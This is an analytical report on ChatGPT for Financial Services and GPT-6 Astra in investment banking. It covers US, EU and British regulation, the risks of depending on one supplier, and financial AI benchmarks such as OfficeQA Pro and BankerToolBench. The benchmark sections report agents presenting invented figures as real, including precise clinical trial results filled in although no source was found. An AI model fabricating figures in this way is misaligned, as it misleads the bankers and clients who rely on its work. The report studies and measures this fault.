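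The rule applies less clearly to a conversation with a chatbot. An email the banker sends to Alder is plainly a communication, but a question the banker types into ChatGPT and then abandons is harder to classify because no other person received it. FINRA has urged firms to record prompts and outputs, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*. Keeping all of them is the cautious choice, and it also helps a bank trace how a wrong figure got into a presentation.

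OpenAI's Compliance Platform lets a bank copy its ChatGPT logs into its own archive. An update to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) describes the logs as immutable files, each covering a set period. That fits the SEC's requirement fairly well, but the bank still has to export the logs, store them for the required period and be able to search them when a regulator asks.

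OpenAI promises to export "supported workspace logs", so some activity may be missing. A manual from the security company Enkrypt AI gives an idea of what the logs cover. Enkrypt's link to ChatGPT Enterprise can monitor the text of uploaded files, the queries sent to connectors and the results that come back. It doesn't cover programs that a bank's own developers build on OpenAI's models, because their activity doesn't appear in the ChatGPT logs. A bank that uses both ChatGPT and its own programs would need a second system of records.

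OpenAI doesn't specify in its launch announcement whether the logs include features specific to the finance product, such as the highlighted passages behind a citation, changes to a template or the code of a dashboard. A bank can test this by having an employee run a scripted task that uses each feature, then having a compliance officer try to reconstruct the work from the exported files alone. If the files show the final valuation but not the source of the adjusted EBITDA, the bank must save that evidence some other way.

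Retention settings can conflict with record-keeping. A bank may want ChatGPT to delete the Alder conversations quickly, to limit what a hacker could steal, yet the SEC may expect the bank to produce them two years later. It can do both only if the export runs reliably before the deletion. Cyberhaven's *ChatGPT Enterprise Deployment Documentation*, a manual from another security company, states that conversations deleted by users remain available to the compliance system for up to 30 days, and that 99% of events appear in the logs within 30 minutes. If the export fails unnoticed for six weeks, the bank could therefore lose conversations permanently. Because of the logging delay, the bank can use the logs to discover a leak after it has happened but has to rely on permissions to prevent one.

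Such a failure is quite possible, because OpenAI changes the system from time to time. In March 2026 it introduced a new way of exporting conversations and told customers that the old one would stop working on 5 June. Any bank that missed the notice risked a gap in its archive. A bank could easily guard against this by setting an alert for when the daily number of exported conversations drops to zero.

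### Review before material reaches a client

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires firms to supervise their employees' work, and Rule 2210 sets standards for what firms send to investors and clients. Material for ordinary investors generally needs approval from a qualified supervisor before the firm uses it. For material that goes only to institutions, such as a pitchbook for a large company, the firm may set its own review procedures, with training and spot checks if it doesn't review every document in advance. Both rules apply equally whether a junior banker or ChatGPT wrote the first draft.

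The controls in OpenAI's announcement don't include an approval step for client material. A bank can use roles to limit who creates a pitchbook and can turn off the actions that would let ChatGPT send it, but supervisors have to sign off through the bank's own process. Templates can insert the required disclaimers, but a misleading growth forecast is unacceptable even with a disclaimer.

FINRA found that firms mostly used generative AI to summarise long documents and extract key data, often for internal purposes, InvestmentNews reported. A product that makes finished pitchbooks extends that use to documents clients see, where mistakes are more serious. Models still make mistakes in them, so a bank that produces twice as many drafts will need more of its supervisors' time or have to accept a shallower review. In DLA Piper's reading of the FINRA report, the regulator expects at least some human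 oversight or adapted quality checks and warns against relying too heavily on automation.

A reviewer of the Birch valuation needs the final slides, the workbook, the citations and a note of the choices that changed the answer, such as the peers that the banker rejected. If a bank used a second AI model to check the first, it would need to test the second model too. FINRA allows AI in a firm's supervisory system, but according to DLA Piper it suggests that the firm's procedures then consider the "integrity, reliability and accuracy" of that model.

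### Model risk after the changes of 2026

Banks use statistical models to set loan terms and measure potential losses, and a faulty model can cost them a lot of money. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on managing this "model risk". The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on 17 April 2026, so an assessment of the new product under SR 11-7 would be out of date.

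The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider such models "novel and rapidly evolving", so it does not cover GPT-6 Astra. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law, and they expect each bank to use its own risk management to set controls for any tool the guidance leaves out.

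The spreadsheets that the product creates may fall under the guidance even though the product itself doesn't. The regulators define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to produce an estimate, and exclude simple arithmetic in spreadsheets. Adding $12 million of restructuring costs back to EBITDA is simple arithmetic, but a ten-year discounted cash flow valuation with several scenarios looks much more like a model, whoever built it. A bank that treats such workbooks as models has reason to apply what the guidance calls "effective challenge", a critical review by experts who are independent enough to object and senior enough to get changes made.

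The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said regulators planned to seek public comment on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. According to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*, the OCC repeated this plan in a later report and supported banks' efforts to bring AI into core functions. The OCC also named difficulties, including the lack of explanations for a model's output and unsettled methods for validating models.

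The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, partly filled the gap with a framework for its bank examiners. The title follows a presidential order that renamed artificial intelligence. The OCC tells examiners to look mainly at what would happen if a system failed and how much freedom it has to act. For example, it judges that a simple program that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

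Drafting a pitchbook may not be as low-risk as that reasoning suggests. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) also lists the sensitivity of the data and the scope of a system's permissions among the factors a bank may weigh. A ChatGPT workspace that holds the Alder bid and can write to shared folders has more sensitive data and broader permissions than one that summarises public filings. The law firm notes that a bank may treat prompts, outputs and logs as new data to govern. This applies to the deal team's workspace because its logs also contain the confidential information.

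The framework sets no enforceable standards. The OCC supervises national banks, while deal teams usually work for an affiliated broker-dealer. The framework may still influence those teams, because large groups tend to write one AI policy for all their businesses. Banking regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

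British regulators define models more broadly than US regulators do. Since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority's policy SS1/23 has covered methods with qualitative as well as numerical output. The policy applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, and the regulator expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk. For a group that operates in both countries, the product could fall outside the US guidance but within the British policy, so the group may prefer to assess it once, to the stricter standard.

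### Dependence on OpenAI

If a bank uses one supplier for its research, spreadsheets and presentations, an outage at that supplier can disrupt all three. *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that by October regulators in the US and Europe were examining banks' ability to recover from serious disruption. In the same month, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who said that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. FINRA has also warned that an outage or breach at a critical supplier could affect many firms at once, according to GRC Report.

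US bank regulators issued guidance on suppliers in 2023. It covers planning, checks on the supplier, the contract, monitoring and the end of the relationship, and leaves banks responsible for work they outsource. The EU has gone further with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a binding regulation that has applied to banks and investment firms since January 2025. An American bank's subsidiary in Frankfurt must follow DORA even if head office in New York buys the software.

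Under DORA, the subsidiary has to enter its contract for the product in a register of technology suppliers. The contract must specify where the supplier stores and processes data and how the bank gets its data back if the supplier goes bankrupt. OpenAI has a help article on the regions where it can store ChatGPT data and run its models, but the bank also needs to know where data goes when a connector sends it to another company.

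DORA adds stricter duties when a supplier supports a "critical or important" function, meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, services or legal compliance. The bank then needs a tested plan for leaving the supplier and the right to inspect and audit it. Today a bank could reasonably argue that making pitchbooks doesn't qualify, since its staff can return to Excel and PowerPoint. That argument would be weaker if the bank later employed fewer junior bankers because the product does their work.

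EU authorities can also supervise the most important technology suppliers directly. Their first list of these suppliers, from November 2025, has 19 companies, including Microsoft, Bloomberg and a unit of LSEG, but not OpenAI. Until OpenAI is added, each bank has to use its contract with OpenAI to get the information it needs.

A bank should find it easier to leave OpenAI than to leave many banking systems, because the finished work is in ordinary Office files. But citations to the built-in data link to OpenAI's own copies of the sources, so they may stop working when the contract ends. If a regulator asked about the Birch valuation two years later, the bank might have the spreadsheet but no quick way to show where its numbers came from. The bank could avoid this by saving the cited pages with each finished valuation, where the data licence permits it.

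## Tests of finding and calculating financial figures

The simplest way to test a model's financial work is to ask questions with one right answer, such as what a company's revenue was in a given year, and count the correct replies. A computer can mark the replies, so testers can put the same questions to every new model. These tests leave out much of what makes a valuation good or bad, including the choice of which companies to compare against.

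In its launch announcement, OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "state of the art" at retrieving information, reasoning about finance and producing documents, all of which financial work requires. Tests with a single correct answer can help assess the first two. The launch scores in circulation come from OfficeQA Pro, which tests whether a model can find and calculate figures in US government reports. GPT-6 Astra reportedly scored 69.9%, compared with 60.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

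Databricks, a US data and AI software company, created the test, which Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi, Collins and colleagues (2026) describe in *OfficeQA Pro*. One account of the launch wrongly credits it to OpenAI, which wrote the questions for a different test, the internal banking benchmark it cited in March.

### How OfficeQA Pro works

The questions are about the US Treasury Bulletin, which the Treasury published monthly from 1939 to 1982 and quarterly after that. The collection has 89,000 pages and more than 26 million numbers. Issues from before 1996 are scans of paper documents. Databricks removed the hidden text in many of the files, so an AI system has to extract the numbers from the page itself. Many tables have headings within headings, units change over the decades, and the Treasury often revises a figure in a later issue.

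One question is how much US national defence spending differed between 1940 and 1953, using the monthly figures and correcting for inflation. The model has to find two bulletins, add up 24 monthly values, look up a price index on the web and round the result to two decimal places. About 62% of the questions need more than basic arithmetic, such as a linear regression. Some of these are also among the 22% that need a figure from the internet, such as an old exchange rate, and 3% of the questions involve reading a chart.

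Databricks wrote the first questions and hired annotators to write more. A second person answered each question from the same pages, and a third looked into any disagreement. Reviewers also examined cases where AI agents gave conflicting answers, to reword ambiguous questions and correct wrong answer keys.

To make the test harder, Databricks then removed questions that leading models could answer from memory, which left 246. It ran two AI agents on those and set aside the 113 that both answered correctly. The remaining 133 make up OfficeQA Pro. A model that answered 93 of them correctly would score 70%, but if it also answered all 113 easier questions, it would score about 84% on the full set of 246. A score of 70% on OfficeQA Pro therefore doesn't mean that a model gets 30% of ordinary lookups wrong.

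An answer normally counts only if the number is exactly right, though the marking program ignores differences in punctuation and common abbreviations. Databricks also reports scores that allow some relative error, defined as |ŷ − y| / |y|, where y is the true value and ŷ is the model's answer. If the true value is $543 million, an answer of $543.1 million has an error of about 0.02%, so it fails the exact test but passes with a tolerance of 0.1%. Exact marking suits a number that a banker copies from a filing, but it would make little sense for a discounted cash flow valuation, where an error of 0.02% is trivial next to the uncertainty in the growth rate.

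### Where the first models failed

For the March 2026 paper, Databricks tested three leading models of the time. Each got fewer than 3% of the questions right from memory alone, and the best reached 11.3% with web search. The models did much better as agents, which can search files, run code and work through many steps. Databricks gave the agents either the whole archive or only the pages they needed, as the original PDFs or as text that its own software had extracted.

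| Model | Whole archive, PDFs | Whole archive, extracted text | Relevant pages, PDFs | Relevant pages, extracted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 48.1 | 54.1 | 60.9 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 36.1 | 56.4 | 54.9 | 65.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 18.1 | 29.3 | 39.1 | 46.6 |

*Percentage of the 133 questions that each agent answered exactly, from Opsahl-Ong and colleagues.*

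GPT-5.4 gained 20 points from getting the documents as clean text. Databricks has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the extraction software, which also beat two competing tools in the paper. But clean text plausibly explains the gain, since agents that worked from the PDFs misread digits, garbled text and shifted table columns.

OpenAI's built-in data should avoid some of these errors, because OpenAI indexes it in advance and recent company filings are digital. When GPT-5.4 received the relevant PDF pages directly, it did about 15% worse on documents from the 1930s to the 1970s than on later ones. OfficeQA Pro may well understate models' accuracy on lookups in modern filings.

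The last column of the table shows that even with the right pages in clean text, the best agent got a third of the questions wrong. Most of the remaining errors came from rounding too early or using the wrong formula, such as the one for sample variance instead of population variance. Agents also took values from the wrong row or column, and better search wouldn't fix any of these errors.

GPT-5.4 also scored 87.3% on OpenAI's internal investment banking benchmark. That benchmark and OfficeQA Pro measure different things, and OfficeQA Pro uses questions chosen for their difficulty, but a bank that saw only one score would get a very different impression of the model than a bank that saw only the other.

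When figures had been revised, agents often took the first plausible number they found, even when Databricks had told them to use the latest one. For example, the Bulletin of September 2013 gave US liabilities to foreigners for March, May and June, and the December issue changed all three values. When Databricks tried to make agents check for revisions, they often repeated the same searches, filled up their context windows and lost results they had already confirmed.

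Companies also restate their figures. Suppose a company reports revenue of $500 million for 2024, sells a division, and restates the 2024 figure as $450 million in its next annual report. Revenue for 2025 is $470 million. A model that takes each year's figure from that year's report will calculate a 6% fall, although the continuing business grew by 4.4%.

People also found the test difficult. Databricks gave 30 questions from the full set to three annotators who had helped to write other questions. Working from the whole archive in its original form, they averaged 34.6% and took 31 minutes per question. The three AI agents averaged 50% and took 15 minutes. The annotators chose figures that differed subtly from the right ones, answered in the wrong units and made typing errors, such as 0.8525 for 0.88525. The comparison was small, and the annotators weren't bankers. They also worked without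 a reviewer, whereas a bank would normally have a second person check important figures.

### What GPT-6 Astra's scores mean

GPT-6 Astra answered 93 of the 133 questions correctly (69.9%) and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 80 (60.2%), so Astra made about a quarter fewer errors. If the questions are a sample of those Databricks could have asked, each score has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than those margins suggest because both models answered the same questions. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

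Comparisons with other companies' models need more care, since changing the set-up alone raised GPT-5.4's score from 36% to 65%. Agentpedia, a small technology site, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 57.9% in a vision-based evaluation by Databricks, in which the model presumably read images of the pages. If GPT-6 Astra worked from extracted text, part of its 12-point lead would come from the format of the documents. A bank should ask OpenAI what set-up produced the 69.9%.

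The test questions and answers are also public. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a model could look them up, though they saw no sign that the models they tested had done so. GPT-6 Astra came out months later, so its training data could include some of the answers. Databricks plans another set of questions that it will keep private.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's general release page, doesn't list OfficeQA Pro but has scores for other retrieval tests. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5%, against 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra's score is the highest among the models OpenAI lists, but by less than one point.

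GPT-6 Astra improved far more on MRCR, a test in which a model must pick the right passage from several very similar ones in a long text. On texts of roughly 500,000 to one million tokens, Astra scored 96.3%, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model used by a banker has to do something similar when a stack of filings contains almost the same table for each of eight years, but MRCR doesn't use financial documents.

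For each model, OpenAI reports the best score from any effort setting, so a banker who chooses low effort to save money may not get the same accuracy. OpenAI ran the tests in a research environment or through its developer interface, and says answers in ChatGPT may differ slightly. The scores don't show how often ChatGPT for Financial Services finds the right figure in its built-in data, because that depends on OpenAI's index and what the data providers supply as well as on the model.

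There is less evidence from outside OpenAI. Model ML, which makes AI software for financial firms, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on the Composite, its own benchmark of financial tasks. The test covered five areas, including analytical finance and financial workflows. OpenAI reports that on the same benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol used 36% fewer tokens per workbook than Claude Opus 5 in an Excel task, a result more relevant to cost than to accuracy. Model ML uses the Composite to decide which model should handle each client task, so it has a practical reason to rank models correctly. But it isn't a neutral judge, because it had early access to GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI promotes Model ML's product on its website.

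OpenAI's release page includes one general score from an independent tester, Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index gave GPT-6 Astra 61.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 65.7. The index covers much more than finance, so GPT-6 Astra could still be the better model for a banker. Anthropic describes a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, as "setting a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences". A bank can't use the companies' competing claims to choose between their models unless both models answer the same financial questions from the same documents.

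### From one figure to a whole workbook

A valuation workbook can easily contain 100 figures from company filings. If the model gets each figure right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The workbook would contain one error on average, and the chance of two or more would be about 26%. For a 95% chance of no errors, the model would need an accuracy of about 99.95% per figure, or about one error in every 2,000 figures.

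The same calculation helps explain how a capable model can score only 70% on OfficeQA Pro. A model that gets each step right 96.5% of the time will correctly answer about 70% of questions that take ten steps.

Real errors tend to occur together. A model that opens the wrong year's filing gets every figure from that filing wrong, and a model that reads thousands as millions repeats the mistake down the whole column. Suppose the 100 figures come from ten filings, ten from each, and the model's only error is opening the wrong filing, which it does 1% of the time. The workbook still has one wrong figure on average, but the chance that it has none rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Each wrong filing produces ten wrong figures, which a reviewer may notice more easily than a single error, unless all ten look plausible.

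OfficeQA Pro provides some evidence that agents repeat their errors across runs. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues ran each of three agents four times on the same questions and took the most common answer. This improved accuracy only modestly, and the strongest agents gained least. If the mistakes in each run had been unrelated, choosing the most common answer would have removed many of them. So a bank can't treat matching answers from two runs of the product as confirmation.

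A check works better when it uses a different method from the one that made the error. If a banker catches nine out of ten mistakes by opening the cited pages, the error rate in the first example falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance that the workbook has no errors rises from 37% to about 90%. If the banker catches only half, that chance is about 61%. At 30 seconds per citation, checking all 100 figures would take 50 minutes. Without links to the right tables, it could take most of a day.

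Some figures are also much riskier than others. Suppose 90 of a workbook's 100 figures are simple lookups that the model gets right 99.9% of the time, and the other ten are adjusted or restated figures that it gets right 91% of the time. Average accuracy is still about 99%, but the chance of a perfect workbook is about 36%. If the banker checks the ten difficult figures and corrects any errors, which takes about five minutes, the chance rises to 91%. The banker has to know which ten to check, and single-answer tests can help by showing what kinds of question models get wrong.

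Spreadsheet formulas can catch other errors with almost no work. They can test whether the divisions' revenues add up to the total and whether the balance sheet balances, which will expose many misread digits. These tests won't catch a balance sheet from the wrong year, because it will also balance.

Citations have a similar weakness with revised figures. In the restatement example, a banker who clicks on the 2024 revenue will see $500 million highlighted in the 2024 report, as the model stated. The restated figure of $450 million is in the next year's report, which the citation doesn't mention.

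## Tests of complete spreadsheets and pitchbooks

A workbook with the right figures can still be of little use to a bank if its formulas don't update, its forecasts rest on odd assumptions, or the slides made from it show different numbers. Some testers therefore give an AI agent a complete banking task and grade the finished files against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Grading by hand is slow, so another AI model usually does it.

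*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, April 2026) is the most detailed public test of this kind for investment banking. It gave nine AI models 100 tasks based on the work of junior bankers. All nine models came out before GPT-6 Astra, so their scores are out of date, but the method and the faults it exposed still help in reading newer tests. Nearly all of the researchers work for Handshake AI, which supplies AI labs with professionals who train and evaluate models. The company therefore benefits if models still need expert help.

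### How bankers shaped the tasks

In all, 502 current and former bankers contributed. In one survey, 193 rated how often junior bankers' tasks come up and how long they take. Another 129 answered questions about where AI would be valuable, and eight gave hour-long interviews. Lau and colleagues used the answers to set the mix of tasks, so that work that takes up more of a banker's week appears more often. The remaining 172 spent over 5,700 hours writing and reviewing the tasks. Some of them had worked at Morgan Stanley or Evercore, OpenAI's two design partners.

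Each author recreated a job from their own time at a bank, completed it to produce a model answer, and wrote a rubric. At least three other bankers then reviewed the result. The jobs took people five hours on average and 21 at most. Of the 100 tasks, 62 concern mergers and acquisitions, 86 require an Excel file, and 36 require a spreadsheet, slides and a PDF that are consistent with one another.

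The agent gets a folder of files and three data sources, which provide SEC filings, company logos and market data on about 690 US companies. It connects to the sources through MCP, the standard behind most of ChatGPT's connectors. The agent can run code but can't search the web, and it sees only data from before the date of the task.

A typical rubric has about 150 criteria, each of which an output passes or fails. The bankers gave each criterion a weight of 1, 3, 5 or 10, with 10 for critical ones. The score is the weight of the passed criteria as a percentage of the total weight. With only three criteria, weighted 10, 5 and 3, an output that failed only the second would score 13/18, or 72%.

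### Two example tasks

One task is to build a spreadsheet that tests whether the defence company Raytheon should buy its rival General Dynamics. Raytheon would pay 20% above the market price, with 60% of the total in new shares and most of the rest in borrowed money. The main question is whether the deal would raise Raytheon's earnings per share. The spreadsheet also needs three switches, including one for whether Raytheon refinances General Dynamics' debt or takes it over.

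The banker who wrote the task calculated that earnings per share would rise by 14.5%, from $4.85 to $5.56. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 calculated a rise of 15.2%, from $4.92 to $5.66. GPT-5.4's workbook scored 54 out of 100 on the 167 criteria, though a manager who saw only the earnings figures might think it as good as the banker's.

The agent's spreadsheet passed a critical criterion on funding because its total of $119.3 billion was within 5% of the banker's $122.6 billion. It failed another because Raytheon's balance sheet didn't balance. The agent had left out $1.8 billion of minority interest, the part of Raytheon's subsidiaries that belongs to outside investors. The agent also typed in Raytheon's net income as a number where the rubric required a formula.

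Some criteria test whether the agent's answer matches one banker's judgement. A second task is to value Uber using discounted cash flow. The instructions give the discount rate and the EBITDA multiple at the end of the forecast, but not the growth rates of revenue or costs. The banker assumed that revenue would grow by 7% a year and costs by 6%, which gives EBITDA of $9.8 billion in 2031. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 assumed that costs would fall sharply as a share of revenue and reached $20 billion. Its enterprise value of $174.7 billion failed a critical criterion, which required a figure within 5% of the banker's $84.5 billion.

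Unless the accompanying files set the growth rates, that criterion penalises a different forecast as if it were a miscalculation. Claude's forecast may well be too optimistic, but a reviewer would want to debate it before rejecting it. The workbook, which scored 44, also had a more obvious fault in that it contained no formulas.

### Checking the automatic grader

The grader runs on Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a Google model. It can open a workbook, inspect the formulas and run code to test them, for about 50 cents a task. To check the grader's accuracy, two bankers separately marked 1,356 criteria on outputs from 13 tasks, and a third settled their disagreements. The grader matched the final marks 88.2% of the time, while the two bankers agreed with each other 84.6% of the time.

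Lau and colleagues conclude that the grader is about as reliable as a trained person. A fairer comparison measures the grader and both bankers against the settled marks. One banker matched those marks 90.9% of the time and the other 85.8%, with the grader in between. This comparison still favours the bankers slightly, because their own marks helped to decide the settled ones.

The grader is also somewhat lenient. It passed 93% of the criteria that the bankers passed, but also 19% of those they failed. For criteria about following instructions, it passed 40% of those the bankers failed. If the overall rates held for the whole test, and ignoring the criteria's weights, a grader score of 58 would correspond to about 53 from bankers.

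### Scores and bankers' verdicts

| Model | Developer | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 58.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 56.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 53.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 53.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 52.3 |
| GLM 5 | Open model | 46.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | Open model | 42.6 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 31.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 29.4 |

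*Averages over 100 tasks and three runs, from Lau and colleagues.*

Each model did every task three times. Average scores varied by only one or two points between runs, and the models' ranking never changed. GPT-5.4 met every critical criterion on 2% of tasks.

To learn what the scores mean to bankers, Lau and colleagues also asked 21 of them how close outputs from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were to something they would send to their vice president or managing director. None of the 172 ratings was the top one, "Sendable as-is". Outputs that scored at least 80 were 3.35 times as likely as the others to get one of the two best ratings, so the researchers made 80 the pass mark. GPT-5.4 reached it on 16% of tasks in an average run, and on 13% of tasks in all three runs.

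Those two percentages are surprisingly close. If each run had an independent 16% chance of success, three runs in a row would succeed only 0.4% of the time. GPT-5.4 evidently could do certain tasks fairly reliably and failed at most others, so a bank would gain more from learning which tasks it can do than from running every request three times.

Press coverage made the verdict sound broader than it was. The title of The Decoder's article, *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*, uses the number of bankers who contributed to the whole project, but 21 bankers supplied the ratings. The researchers say no output was "client-ready", although they had asked about sending work to a boss. A question about clients would hardly have produced higher ratings, because a banker might send a vice president a rough draft that would never go to a client.

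The lower ratings are a better measure of whether the drafts were useful. According to TokenFeed's *500 bankers grade AI's work*, the bankers judged 27% of the outputs unusable and 41% in need of major rework. The remaining outputs, about a third, needed moderate or light edits. The Decoder reports that more than half of the bankers would still use the AI's work as a starting point.

### Faults behind a polished surface

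Lau and colleagues used a language model, with some human review, to find the first serious mistake in each of GPT-5.4's failed runs. The mistake was faulty code or formulas in 41% of these runs, bad reasoning about finance in 27%, giving up the search for data too soon in 18%, and making up figures in 13%.

In one task, the agent had to show how Datadog's earnings would change if it bought a rival software company, PagerDuty, with cash, shares or a mixture. The agent did the calculation in a separate program and pasted the results into Excel. It had written a function for inserting formulas but never used it, so if a banker changed the purchase price, no other figure would update. The workbook scored 22.

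Claude Opus 4.6 often made the same mistake in files that looked good. When bankers compared its work with GPT-5.4's in a blind test, they preferred the output with the higher rubric score 83% of the time on accuracy but only 52% of the time on formatting, about what chance would produce. Many of the bankers later admitted that they hadn't checked whether the important cells held formulas. Experienced people can evidently miss a basic fault in a tidy spreadsheet, at least when they are comparing two files for a study rather than doing client work.

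Other mistakes concerned the substance of a deal. One agent added $75 million of expected cost savings to revenue. In a presentation, annual revenue was $189.5 billion on one slide and $201 billion on the next. For a table of competing drugs, GPT-5.4 looked for a company's filings and found none, but still filled in precise clinical trial results, even though the request had called for a source for every figure.

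ChatGPT for Financial Services might avoid some of these faults. An invented trial result would have no passage to cite, which should at least make a careful reader suspicious. Templates could also help, since scores rose significantly when Lau and colleagues added banking conventions and layout instructions to the requests, though wrong financial logic and broken formulas remained.

### Later tests of GPT-6 Astra

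Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) tests newer models on similar work. Its tasks would take an expert at least five hours, and Vals AI keeps the scored tasks private so developers can't train on them. For half of each model's score, the agent fills in a prepared workbook, and a program compares the cells with the correct values. For the other half, the agent starts with an empty file, and an AI model grades the result against a rubric.

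As of 20 October 2026, GPT-6 Astra ranked eleventh of 77 models with a score of 71.7%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 76.7%, and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the only model also tested on BankerToolBench, scored 52.6%. It had been fewer than five points behind GPT-5.4 in the spring, so the leading models have probably improved a good deal since then.

When Astra built workbooks from an empty file, it passed 87% of the checks on presentation, the highest share of any model, and 89% of those on formulas, but only 60% of those on numbers. A formula can link to the right cells and still give the wrong answer if one of those cells contains a wrong number. Astra did best on merger models, at 83%, and scored 62% on leveraged buyouts and 64% on discounted cash flows, where an early mistake carries through a long chain of calculations. Vals AI cautions that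 even high scores mean the work is substantial but incomplete.

Model ML, the finance software company that tested Astra before its release, reported better results for Astra. The model came first in four of the company's five categories and beat Claude Fable 5.1 in all five. The largest improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol that Model ML describes was in making PowerPoint presentations, where Astra scored 80.9 to Sol's 72.3 and took a median of 290 seconds, compared with 441 for Sol. Both models completed 95% of their decks. At $4.65 a task, Astra cost more than twice as much as Sol but about a third as much as Fable 5.1, which scored 80.8.

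Model ML shows two pairs of slides as examples. In one pair, about five product families, Astra put a picture beside each family and lined up the revenue and growth figures in columns, while Sol illustrated only one family and put the rest in a dense table. Astra's slide would look better to a client, but the improvement is in design. The report doesn't give the number of tasks or explain how Model ML graded them. Its conclusion that the best model depends on the task also suits Model ML, whose software chooses between models for its customers.

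Mercor, which sells expert services to AI developers, tests models on 100 banking analyst tasks. Its *Best AI models for investment banking analysts* lists Astra at 70.3%, less than three points behind the leader, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excel models (Vals AI) | 71.7 | 72.3 | 76.7 | 72.2 |
| PowerPoint creation (Model ML) | 80.9 | 72.3 | 80.8 | – |
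| Financial workflows (Model ML) | 72.4 | – | 60.0 | 76.3 |
| Banking analyst tasks (Mercor) | 70.3 | – | 71.1 | 73.2 |

*Scores out of 100. A dash means that the source gives no figure for the model.*

Astra beats Fable 5.1 by 12 points in one row of the table and loses by five in another. On this evidence, it is among the best models for banking work and is particularly good at slides, but it has no clear lead in spreadsheets. All these testers ran the model in their own software, so the scores don't reflect OpenAI's built-in data, citations or templates.

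Agents have also improved on a stricter measure, which gives no credit for partly correct work. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann, Fennelly and colleagues, January 2026) reported that the best agent completed 24% of its banking, consulting and legal tasks. A later ranking, Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents*, puts the best agent at 71.3% on the banking tasks. The two scores cover different mixes of tasks, so the exact improvement is hard to measure. The banking tasks are also much smaller than those in BankerToolBench. By Lau and colleagues' count, they take a person about 1.4 hours each, and only 17% require a file.

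Reliability is also a problem outside banking. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) describes a test of spreadsheet and document analysis in 14 fields. Each model tried every question five times, and the best model, Claude Opus 5, got only 54% of the questions right on all five attempts.

### The software around the model

A model needs other software, which developers call a harness, to fetch data, run calculations and lay out slides. Lau and colleagues tested two models in three general-purpose harnesses and found that the choice of harness changed the scores by about two points at most. ChatGPT for Financial Services is largely a harness built for banking, and that kind might make more difference.

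In September 2026, *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (Gibert, Despujols and Rochet) studied software built around Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model that a bank can run on its own servers. Ordinary code does the calculations and stores each figure in a register with its unit, period and source. Prepared outlines decide what goes on each page, and templates supply some of the text. If the model writes a number that isn't in the register, the software rejects it. For example, if the register has net debt at 2.99 times EBITDA, the model can't round this to "about 3.0".

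The researchers used the system to make 17 presentations about real companies from public information, including credit reviews, financing pitches and merger advice. They also had the same model write all 17 directly from a short prompt, with the same financial data but no harness. Seven AI judges scored both sets out of 100. Every judge gave the presentations made with the harness higher scores on average, by 8.5 to 16.9 points. The largest gain in content was in consistency and how easily a reader could check the figures.

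To check whether the harness version's advantage came only from nicer slides, Gibert and colleagues removed the layout and gave five judges the plain text. The harness version won with every judge on all 17 presentations, by 20 to 34 points out of 95. It also roughly matched the much more powerful Claude Opus 5.5, which had no harness.

The comparison favours the harness, however, because its developers had spent several rounds fixing defects in these same 17 presentations, many of which an AI judge had pointed out, while the model without the harness got one attempt at each. The study did not include new tasks, so it does not show how much of the gain would carry over to a new client. It also tested the whole system at once, so the register, the templates and the checks may have contributed very different amounts to the gain.

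### How the choice of judge changes the score

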